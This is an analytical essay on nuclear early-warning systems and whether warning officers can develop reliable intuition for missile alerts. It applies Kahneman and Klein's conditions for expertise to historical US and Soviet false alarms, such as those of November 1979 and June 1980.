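# Whether intuitive expertise can form for nuclear alerts that have never been real

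## The missile-warning chain and the judgments it asks for

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States and Russia (and the Soviet Union before it) each use satellites, radars and duty officers to watch for an attack day and night, so that a leader could learn of one before the first warhead lands. Over the decades their systems have produced a number of false alarms but have never detected a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one.

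The officers and leaders in this system would have minutes to judge an alert, and people who must judge quickly tend to rely on intuition, a sense of what is happening and how to respond that comes without conscious reasoning. Psychologists largely agree that intuition becomes reliable only where the setting offers dependable cues and people repeatedly learn whether they judged correctly. No nuclear alert has ever been real, but that does not rule out trained intuition, because an alert requires several judgments from several people, some of whom have had a great deal of practice.

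### From the satellite to the president

A US warning starts when infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust during the boost phase, the first four to seven minutes of flight, when the motor burns. The present satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which the Space Force began to deploy in 2011 to replace a 1970s system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States then detect the missile itself once it has climbed above their horizon.

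Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the system compared each new infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles, and that phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground could produce similar signatures. Making the system more sensitive therefore lowers the risk that a real attack goes unrecognized, but it also produces more false alarms.

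Commanders balance speed against false reports differently for different missiles. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. Under that instruction, which may since have been replaced, commanders abroad accept more false reports of short-range missiles in exchange for speed, but warning of an attack on North America must be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that real information often meets that standard, and according to the instruction, no adjustment can rule out anomalous reports. The U.S. Air Force cautions that satellite data alone cannot give unambiguous warning of a strategic attack, which is one reason for having radars as a second kind of sensor.

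The warning crew are the officers on duty who read the data and say whether a missile attack is under way. The crew that matters most here works for NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that warns both governments of an attack on North America. When the crew cannot dismiss a signal at once, a series of conference calls begins, each with more senior people than the last.

Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference. Duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference to evaluate sensor data, and NORAD's commander ended it by judging whether there was a threat. If there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could also order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences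 and another 78 on possible threats to North America; in the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. The 147 conferences on possible threats averaged nearly two a week over the eighteen months. There were four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and as of October 1980 nobody had convened a missile attack conference.

The names have since changed, at least in part. Hayes's document refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences. There are no current public counts to compare with the earlier ones. The system of escalating conferences seems to have survived. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) found that any senior official can call a conference but that only the gravest situations reach the president.

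Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the US intercontinental missiles in underground silos, reconstructed a detailed timetable for this process. His figures are not an official schedule, and the National Security Archive (2019) calls him the most persistent critic of keeping those missiles ready to fire on warning, so he had a case to make. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) follows a land-based missile fired from Russia.

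| Minutes after launch | Step in Blair's timetable |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the exhaust and sends the data to the command posts |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call advisers to a conference |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
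| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and the crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order |
| 22–27 | US missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

In this sequence, the president hears the options before the radars have confirmed anything. Other estimates of the president's time are close to Blair's seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate primer on launch authority, reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives twelve at most.

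A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves far less time. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight from Russian territory at around 30 minutes and says that a sea-based missile might arrive in half that time. As a rough guide, Blair's timetable has the first US missile leaving its silo about five minutes after the president's order and the last about ten minutes after it. If submarine missiles were to reach the silos at minute 15, a president who wanted to launch any US missiles first would have to decide by about minute 10. To launch them all, the president would have to give the order by about minute 5, one minute after the crew's first report, which leaves hardly any time for a briefing. Hart and Goldwater noted that in 1980 the sensors for submarine missiles already sent their data to all four command posts at once, without passing through NORAD first.

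### Launch on warning

A leader faces the most time pressure when considering launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence alone, before any warhead has exploded. The argument for having the option is that silos cannot move, whereas submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off. If a silo's missile has already been launched, the attacker's warhead hits an empty silo. Chambers and colleagues report that successive US administrations have kept the option while declining to rely on it. They avoid the term "launch on warning" themselves because officials and critics use it and "launch under attack" in conflicting ways.

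Intuition matters much more if a country launches on warning than if it waits for explosions to confirm that the attack is real. A leader who launches on warning has only the crew's judgment and the sensors behind it. Critics of the option therefore point to the false alarms of the Cold War and argue that without it a president would have time for better information. Defenders answer that the president can always wait, and that nobody would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack in the present political climate. That second argument assumes a good deal about what people would think under such pressure, and the political climate can change faster than a missile force can.

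In Moscow the chain involved more people. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructed it mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, since hardly any documents are available. The early-warning system graded each alarm, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Officers at the warning force's command center probably had to evaluate most alarms before the General Staff received them. The General Staff's duty officer would then set up a call with the Soviet leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, who could jointly issue a preliminary command that made a launch possible without ordering it. Podvig argues that they would normally have then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, because the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders and could not have gained enough time to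 launch earlier without great risk. The National Security Archive, by contrast, has described the Soviet posture as hair-trigger, like the American one, but Podvig's account is more detailed.

Russia has since put launch on warning into its published doctrine. The 2020 version reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which is broad enough to cover aircraft. Under either version, someone would still have to decide whether the data were reliable. Podvig reads both passages as proof that the option exists, perhaps published to keep an attacker guessing. He sees no sign that Russia now prefers it, because the geography and the other reasons for waiting have not changed.

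The American posture has changed little. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations described forces that are always ready to launch promptly on warning, though the president is not obliged to order a launch. The warning hardware is changing more, as the Defense Department moves toward many satellites in lower orbits. For fiscal year 2026, the Congressional Research Service reports, the department asked for $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking and counted on another $9.4 billion from separate legislation. Official policy keeps a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, including the actions that inform it. The sensors may still miss some weapons; Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast to go undetected for their whole flight.

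### Four judgments and the practice behind each

Between the first detection of heat and a launch order, people must judge whether the signal is a missile, where it is going, whether it is a nuclear attack, and how to respond. They have learned whether their answers were right far more often for some of these questions than for others.

Satellite operators and warning crews constantly decide whether a signal is a missile. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, and recent wars have brought hundreds in a day. An officer who worked a hundred quiet shifts would be on duty for 600 to 2,000 launches. Later evidence usually shows whether a signal was a missile, because a real missile keeps flying and comes down somewhere.

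Much the same people judge where a missile is going, using computers that project its flight path. In the 1980s, NORAD's command director quickly told everyone on the conference call whether a foreign launch threatened North America, a routine that the staff repeated with each launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. Here too, they can check the judgment against where the missile lands. Crews that warn forces abroad have followed missiles to real targets, including the Iraqi Scuds of the 1991 Gulf War, all of which US satellites detected at launch, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. But nobody at NORAD has watched a hostile missile come toward North America.

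NORAD's commander judges whether the event is a nuclear attack, on the advice of the crew and the conference. The sensors help less with this judgment, because they detect a burning motor and a moving object but not what the warhead contains or why someone fired it. The analysts must therefore also consider other evidence, such as the state of international relations, which Chambers and colleagues list among the checks against false alarms. NORAD's commanders have had to make this judgment many times (147 times in those eighteen months alone, if one counts every possible threat), and none of the events has been a nuclear attack.

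That is experience of a kind, but it cannot show that anyone is able to tell an attack from a false alarm. An officer who said no every time, without looking at the screen, would have the same perfect record. The history gives some idea of how often crews raise the alarm over nothing, but not of how often they would miss an attack, because there has never been one. In 1980, after controllers had quickly recognized that June's computer errors as errors, Senators Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a spell of stray data.

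In the United States, the president alone decides how to respond to a warning, though officers lower down can take smaller protective steps, such as sending bomber crews to start their engines. They have done so during real alerts and seen the results. But according to Chambers and colleagues, officers had correctly identified every past false warning before the president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the public record, no American president has ever had to make that decision on a warning. Boris Yeltsin said that he had activated his nuclear briefcase during a false alarm in 1995, but he had no real attack to learn from either. Chambers and colleagues also found that most of the advisers likely to join a call with the president about a warning have had minimal exposure to the process. Since the end of the Cold War, those with broad portfolios have generally not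 made preparing for it a priority.

In Blair's timetable, the crew first reports at minute 4, giving a single rating of no, medium or high confidence. The rating covers whether there is a missile, whether it is coming toward North America, and whether it is a nuclear threat. An officer may have answered the first question a thousand times but has never seen the answer to the third be yes. A president who hears "high confidence" cannot tell from those words how much of that confidence comes from practice.

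## When intuition is a skill and when it only feels like one

An officer who reports high confidence may not know where it comes from. A guess can come to mind the same way as a judgment based on long practice, quickly and without reasons. To decide whether to trust an intuition, psychologists therefore ask how the person could have learned to make that judgment.

### Intuition as recognition

In 1992, Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied chess players, defined skilled intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. On this view, an expert with a hunch is doing much the same thing as anyone who notices that a friend looks tired.

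Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, so a good move comes to mind without the master calculating every possibility. The skill depends on those patterns. Larrick and Feiler (2015) recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* that masters who glimpsed a board recalled it better than novices if the position was one that occurs in real games, but no better if the pieces were placed at random.

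The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar among fireground commanders, the officers who direct firefighters at a burning building. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco questioned commanders in the 1980s about 156 decisions they had made in unusual incidents. In over 80% of the decisions, the commander saw the situation as a typical case of some kind and knew a typical response. Fewer than 12% showed any sign of side-by-side comparison, although the researchers had expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options.

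Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognizes the situation as familiar, and one plausible action comes to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out in this particular building. If it would work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and if that proves too hard, imagines the next most plausible action. The commander never ranks the options, because the first acceptable one will do.

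The imagining is deliberate, but it relies on the same knowledge as the recognition, such as how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses. Someone without that knowledge may still have an idea come to mind and imagine it working, but neither step is very reliable.

### Two conditions

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions turned out to be wrong, so he and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together. After several years they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out two conditions that follow from Simon's definition. If skilled intuition is recognition, the situation must contain something to recognize, and the person must have had a chance to learn to recognize it.

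Intuitive skill requires two conditions. The environment must be valid, meaning that identifiable cues have a stable relation to what happens next. People must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which takes prolonged practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Where both conditions hold, Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to become skilled eventually.

Their best example of success comes from nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests were positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues the nurses had learned to recognize. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the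 findings.

A trader who picks stocks, by contrast, has no reliable signs to learn, however long their career. If public information could predict how well a stock would do, other traders would have acted on it and the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein say much the same of long-range political forecasting, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Whether a government is about to start a nuclear war is a shorter-range question than Tetlock's, and there may be better signs of it, but nobody has had the chance to learn which signs those are.

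A valid environment can still be very uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, and the skill shows only in better bets over time. Validity also comes in degrees. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most business decisions fall short of high validity but still have far more of it than stock picking.

Some skills take far more practice than others. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, while mastering chess or medicine usually takes thousands of hours. According to Larrick and Feiler, people also stop improving if their practice never gets harder, so 10,000 hours of elementary medical cases would not produce a master diagnostician. The same concern applies to any job in which nearly all the cases are routine.

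### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching and interviewing each one, he felt strongly that he knew how that person would do. Statistics from the training school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even so, his conviction about each new candidate did not weaken, a phenomenon he named the illusion of validity.

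People who lack a skilled answer to a question usually get an intuitive one anyway. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly connected. They have answered an easier question (how precocious was she?) instead. An officer who must say whether an attack is under way might similarly report how closely the screen resembles the attack in a training exercise.

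People also base their confidence on how well the pieces of information fit together, when they should base it on how good the information is. Flimsy and redundant evidence can therefore be very convincing, as when two reports agree because they repeat the same faulty reading.

Recent data suggest that national security officials are also overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments about how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident both when they believed a statement and when they doubted it, but more so when they believed it. A group of 775 people recruited for the same survey were about equally overconfident.

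These survey answers show that people in senior national security posts can be overconfident. But they were quick answers to questions such as whether NATO's members outspend the rest of the world on defense, so they don't show how well a radar operator reads a radar. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, but learning to say 60% instead of 90% only makes a person's stated confidence more realistic, not their guesses more accurate.

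Klein is more confident than Kahneman that experts know their own limits. He points to weather forecasters and engineers, who often refuse to judge matters outside their field, and both men think that clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to encourage this habit. They still conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of skill, and that one should instead look at the environment and the person's history of learning it.

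### Skilled at one task and not at the next

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. In his review, experienced people did well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and photo interpreters, among others. They did badly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

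Photo interpreters and intelligence analysts may study the same missile base, yet they are on opposite lists. The interpreter identifies an object in a still picture, and someone can often check the answer. The analyst may have to say what a foreign government intends to do with the object, and governments change their minds and hide their plans. In a missile alert, judging whether a heat source is a missile is more like the interpreter's task, although the missile moves, while judging whether it is the start of a nuclear attack is more like the analyst's.

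Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in professional life. An auditor may be expert with accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the real skill stops.

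The same idea may settle a disagreement about intelligence analysis. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) includes it among the fields where important tasks may meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. This suggestion, which the paper doesn't test, seems to contradict Shanteau, but both claims could be true of different tasks. Johnston writes in *Reducing Analytic Error* that experts in such work recognize patterns better than novices but make unreliable forecasts.

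Experience can even make it harder to notice where a skill stops applying. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues, from earlier psychological research, that experts who match a pattern outside the field where it holds get the same quick, compelling feeling as when they match it correctly. The strength of that feeling makes careful thought seem unnecessary, whereas a novice's weaker hunch prompts some. If that is right, a warning officer's success with a thousand ordinary launches could make a judgment about an attack feel more reliable than it is.

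### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

A person can also get plenty of feedback and learn something false from it. Robin Hogarth, who studied how people acquire intuitions, called settings where this happens wicked environments. His best-known example, borrowed from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right. But he was infecting his patients by not washing his hands, and each resulting fever or death seemed to confirm his skill.

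*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later made the idea more exact by distinguishing the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In one of the paper's examples, a manager hires only applicants with high test scores and so never finds out how the low scorers would have done. More experience of the same kind would not help, because the manager would still not see how low scorers perform.

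Nuclear warning crews have a gap in their experience like the manager's, since none has ever seen a real attack. Hogarth and colleagues add that people tend to assume the setting where they learned matches the one where they apply what they learned, and that even in theory it is unclear how to correct for cases one has never seen.

Rarity can shift people's judgments even when they get accurate feedback. In a 2025 experiment, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical specialists and novices looked for a type of immature blood cell. Among those who received feedback, the threshold for reporting one changed when the share of such cells fell from 50% to 20%, though it changed less for specialists than for novices. Nobody knows how much further the threshold would move over a career in which the share was zero.

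### Does war count as a valid environment?

Kahneman and Klein's article seems to offer a good argument against applying their conditions strictly to nuclear alerts. They describe warfare and poker as highly valid environments, though very uncertain ones, because the best moves reliably improve one's chances. If people can learn from experience in war, perhaps they can also learn in nuclear war.

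They give the example in passing, and it fits the kinds of combat that recur. Patrols, ambushes and artillery attacks have happened thousands of times, and survivors have passed on what they learned. Researchers have also found recognition-primed decisions in military command and control. But Kahneman and Klein define validity as a relation between cues and events, and some cues to a nuclear attack are much better than others. A missile's exhaust and flight path are valid cues to a launch and its direction, but not to an intention to attack or to the best response. There may be other cues to the intention and the best response. Kahneman and Klein require only that valid cues be specifiable in principle, so the absence of past attacks does not prove that there are none, though it does mean that nobody has had the chance to learn them.

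The warfare example therefore helps with the first condition at most. A general also could not bring the missing skill from conventional combat, because superior performance in one field transfers very little to others, according to Larrick and Feiler.

*Assessing Military Professionals' Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions* describes Klein's distinction between "streetlight" settings, where structured planning works, and "shadow" settings, where ambiguity and time pressure undermine it. An admirer of Klein could object that a nuclear alert is an extreme shadow setting and so calls for an experienced person's judgment. That may be true, but the need for such judgment doesn't give anyone the experience it depends on.

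### Imagined fires and imagined attacks

A better objection, concerning the second condition, is that officers and planners can imagine nuclear attacks, and this should count as experience. Kahneman and Klein say an experienced fireground commander has fought many fires and has probably imagined many more during years of thinking and talking about the work. They count this "virtual experience" as part of what makes the commander skilled.

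Imagination works for the commander because real fires keep it accurate. The imagined fires combine parts of real ones that the commander or colleagues have faced. If the commander imagines something wrongly, sooner or later a real fire will behave differently. An imagined missile attack also has some real parts, since there have been many missile launches, but there has never been a real attack to check the whole scenario against. Suppose the people who write the exercises wrongly assume that an attack would begin with hundreds of missiles. An officer could rehearse that scenario for twenty years and only become more sure of it.

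This does not make simulation useless. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch one outcome after another from a process governed by chance, and then asked them questions about probability that people typically get wrong. The participants did quite well. The experimenters could arrange this because they knew the process and had built it into the simulation. In the same way, the designer of a nuclear exercise can teach what the designer already knows, such as what a launch looks like on a screen or how quickly a conference call must begin. The exercise cannot teach what an enemy would really do, because the designer does not know that either. (How well simulators prepare people for real but rare emergencies is a question for aviation and medicine, where there is evidence.)

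Kahneman and Klein give an example in which experience and imagination both fell short. Firefighters entered a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports had suffered unexpected damage. Steel and fire behaved as regularly there as anywhere, but the firefighters had never had a chance to learn the rules for that situation. They had real skill from years of work in other buildings, but it did not cover this one. This is probably the article's closest case to a first nuclear attack.

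Klein's partial answer is that a real expert can often recognize that a case is abnormal. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* describes a lieutenant who noticed that a house fire was not responding as such fires normally did. When it then grew quieter, he knew that something was wrong and decided not to take any chances. To recognize that the fire was abnormal, he needed only to have seen enough ordinary ones. Some physicians similarly sense that a patient fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis.

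Using a warning crew's experience to notice abnormalities is promising, but a strange system fault and a real attack would both look abnormal. An officer who noticed something abnormal would know to stop relying on habit, but not which of the two was happening. The lieutenant also had an obviously cautious course open to him, whereas people disagree about which course is cautious in a nuclear alert.

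### What experts lose when they have no time

Deliberate search also takes time, and a recent chess study suggests that even the best players choose worse moves when they have less time for it. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) compared games that 20 grandmasters played against the same opponents at two speeds. The players had about three minutes a move in standard games and about seven and a half seconds in blitz. A chess program scored each move by how much worse it was than the best one available. The average loss per move nearly doubled in blitz, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn, and 18 of the 20 players did worse.

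The researchers then looked at 11 world championship matches. When the players had time to spare, their quickest moves were mostly good, which suggests that they knew when they could trust a first impression. With five minutes or less before a deadline, their quick moves became much worse. Vidulich and Tsang conclude that Klein and others have overstated the role of intuition in expertise. However, the evidence is weakened because players can think during the opponent's turn, so some apparently intuitive moves may have come from careful thought.

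Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as fully as any activity can. The study's results do not refute those conditions, which Kahneman and Klein present as necessary for skilled intuition, not as a reason to skip deliberation. Klein's model includes a deliberate step in which the commander imagines carrying out the action. But the study undercuts the hope that enough training would let someone decide as well in almost no time as they would with longer to think.

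### A checklist for judging an intuition

These questions apply separately to each judgment a person makes, because someone who passes for the first judgment in an alert may fail for the next.

1. Do identifiable cues have a stable relation to the right answer?
2. Has this person made this same judgment many times, including in cases where the answer was yes?
3. Did the person find out soon, and unambiguously, whether each judgment was right?
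4. Could the person's own actions, or cases that never came up, have made the feedback misleading?
5. If some of the practice was imagined or simulated, what real events have corrected it?
6. Is there time to check the first impression?

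## What warning crews learn from false alarms and from real launches

Warning crews watch real launches, and they also see equipment fail often enough to learn what a failure looks like. They therefore also have practice at judging whether the system has produced a warning by mistake, which comes before the other judgments. The table applies Kahneman and Klein's two conditions to each judgment about a warning.

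| Judgment | Cues | Has the answer ever been yes? | How the crew finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a fault in the system? | Sensors that show nothing, screens that disagree | Yes, many times | Technicians look for a fault, and no missile arrives |
| Is the signal a missile? | Heat from the exhaust, then a radar track | Yes, thousands of times | The object keeps flying and comes down |
| Is it heading for the people the crew protects? | The projected flight path | Yes for forces abroad, never for North America | The place where it lands |
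| Is it a nuclear attack? | Perhaps its size, its targets and the political situation | Never | Only by learning that it was not one |

### What a real launch teaches

On the night of March 14, 1980, US crews detected Soviet missiles rising from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. Launches from there were not unusual, as Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. But for each missile the system projects a "fan", the area where it might come down, and one fan took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference. It ended five minutes later, when the officers had determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. (Odom's memo mentions two missiles. Hart and Goldwater counted four, fired as part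 of Soviet troop training.)

William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, had joined the call within a minute. He thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference but that calling it was prudent. The officers had to commit themselves early in a strange case and had the answer in five minutes, which is very good feedback for a judgment about where a missile is going. Anyone on duty that night could have learned how misleading a fan can be at the start of a flight, but not how a Soviet attack begins, because the Soviet crews were only training.

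War also gives crews experience with real attacks. US satellites detected the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Al Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, and explosions at the base confirmed the warning within minutes. Crews who warn forces abroad have since correctly reported many other attacks and quickly learned that they were right. For conventional missiles aimed at a base or a city, both conditions for skilled intuition seem to hold about as well as they do for Klein's fireground commanders.

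But no missile fired in any war has carried a nuclear warhead. An officer who assumes that every incoming missile is conventional has always been right, and another thousand conventional attacks would strengthen that assumption. An officer who moves from regional warnings to NORAD may also bring the lower threshold that commanders abroad accept.

### Counting the false alarms

The earliest known false alarm came in October 1960. A new radar in Greenland, part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers quickly realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

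Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms between 1960, when the radars began operating, and March 1978. The most recent was in December 1976. Each time, NORAD's commander had to give an "assessed confidence", a formal rating of how sure he was that the threat was real, and he answered "no".

Brzezinski's figure of seven alarms in about eighteen years must cover only the most serious cases, because NORAD held 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979 alone. Marshal Shulman, the secretary of state's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a U.S. State Department (1979) memo that false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by "a complacency" about handling them.

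Hart and Goldwater's report gives another reason to distrust the totals. NORAD spokesmen estimated that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these incidents before June 1980. An officer on duty during one would have learned something from it, but whoever took over the desk a year later might never have heard of it. Podvig makes a similar point about the Soviet side, where secrecy between parts of the nuclear forces limited what each could learn from the others' mistakes.

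### The test data of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens. According to the National Security Archive, the simulation belonged to software under test on NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain how it had reached the regular display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion.

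In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and properly began the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed discrepancies. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's screen. The officers determined in less than six minutes that the alarm was false. In the meantime, fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard.

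Accounts differ on what NORAD concluded. According to a National Security Archive headline, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but reports that NORAD concluded no attack was under way. Brown's account supports the Foundation's, as does a briefing that December in which NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset.

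Brown and NORAD both had an interest in making the episode look well handled. Still, Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, which would be odd if NORAD had just confirmed an attack by 1,400 missiles, so the Foundation's version is more likely. If the headline is right, there is a major exception to the crews' record of dismissing false alarms.

The officers never got complete feedback on this event, because they learned that the attack was false but not what had gone wrong. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, but he said "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

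### The failed chip of June 1980

Less than three months after that letter, a different part of the same computer system began producing false missile warnings. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents in ten days. On May 28, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while an alternate command post briefly showed 9,000. Officers recognized an anomaly and took no further action.

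On June 3, SAC's screen showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Four minutes later, its screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterward it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having all landed already.

The likely cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. When there was no attack, the messages contained zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of those zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen got its information by another route and never showed the false missiles.

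Hart and Goldwater's staff interviewed Air Force personnel, who gave three reasons they had known the alarm was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Brown added that, because the sensor data was missing, the duty officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

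These reasons are the best evidence in the American record that the officers were using skill rather than automatically dismissing alerts. In a real attack, the sensors would show missiles and the command posts would mostly agree, so the same checks would indicate that the alert was real. Recognizing this type of fault probably meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because the cues are stable and officers find out within minutes whether they read them correctly.

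The checks worked so well in November 1979 and June 1980 because the false data had entered the system after the sensors, so officers could look at the sensors directly and see that they showed no missiles. Officers have less evidence for checking an alarm when the sensor itself misreads something, as the Greenland radar did with the moon and a Soviet satellite did in 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false.

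The officers learned from the false alarm of June 3 and responded faster when it recurred on June 6. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes data almost identical to those of June 3, but the officers did not call a threat assessment conference. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. SAC's alert ended 17 minutes after the first false missiles appeared, compared with 33 minutes on June 3. Between the two alarms, technicians had installed a program to catch a repeat of the error, but it failed to stop the second one.

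They had learned to dismiss a display of 2,000 missiles more quickly. On June 6 that was the right lesson, since the same fault was still there. Brown saw the danger and told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real alarm "to be ignored". Yet SAC also changed its rules to guard against false alarms. Its duty officer had previously sent bomber crews to their aircraft on any indication of attack. After June, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming straight from the sensors. That is a sensible response to a faulty message, but it uses up time that the bombers would need in a real attack.

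### A habit that has always been right

Soviet officers had even more reason to suspect their equipment. According to Podvig, they knew the early-warning system was rather unreliable, and they tended to read ambiguous signals as malfunctions. Alarms reached the General Staff's central command post fairly regularly.

Officers further down the chain of command also doubted their equipment. In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. Only one, a division command center, put its unit on alert. The others recognized the order as a mistake and did not follow the procedure.

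The twenty-nine or so divisions that did not obey the order were right. Podvig's account does not explain how they knew, so it is unclear whether they showed skill. They did if they telephoned other centers or noticed that the order lacked something a real one would contain. If they simply assumed that such an unusual order had to be a fault, they were right only because there was no war. The division that obeyed may have had worse judgment than the rest, or it may just have done what it had trained to do.

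Counting correct answers cannot separate these explanations, because an officer who calls every alert false also scores perfectly. More false alarms would not help, since a crew's score would improve whether it had become more skilled or more dismissive, and the dismissive crew's score would improve faster.

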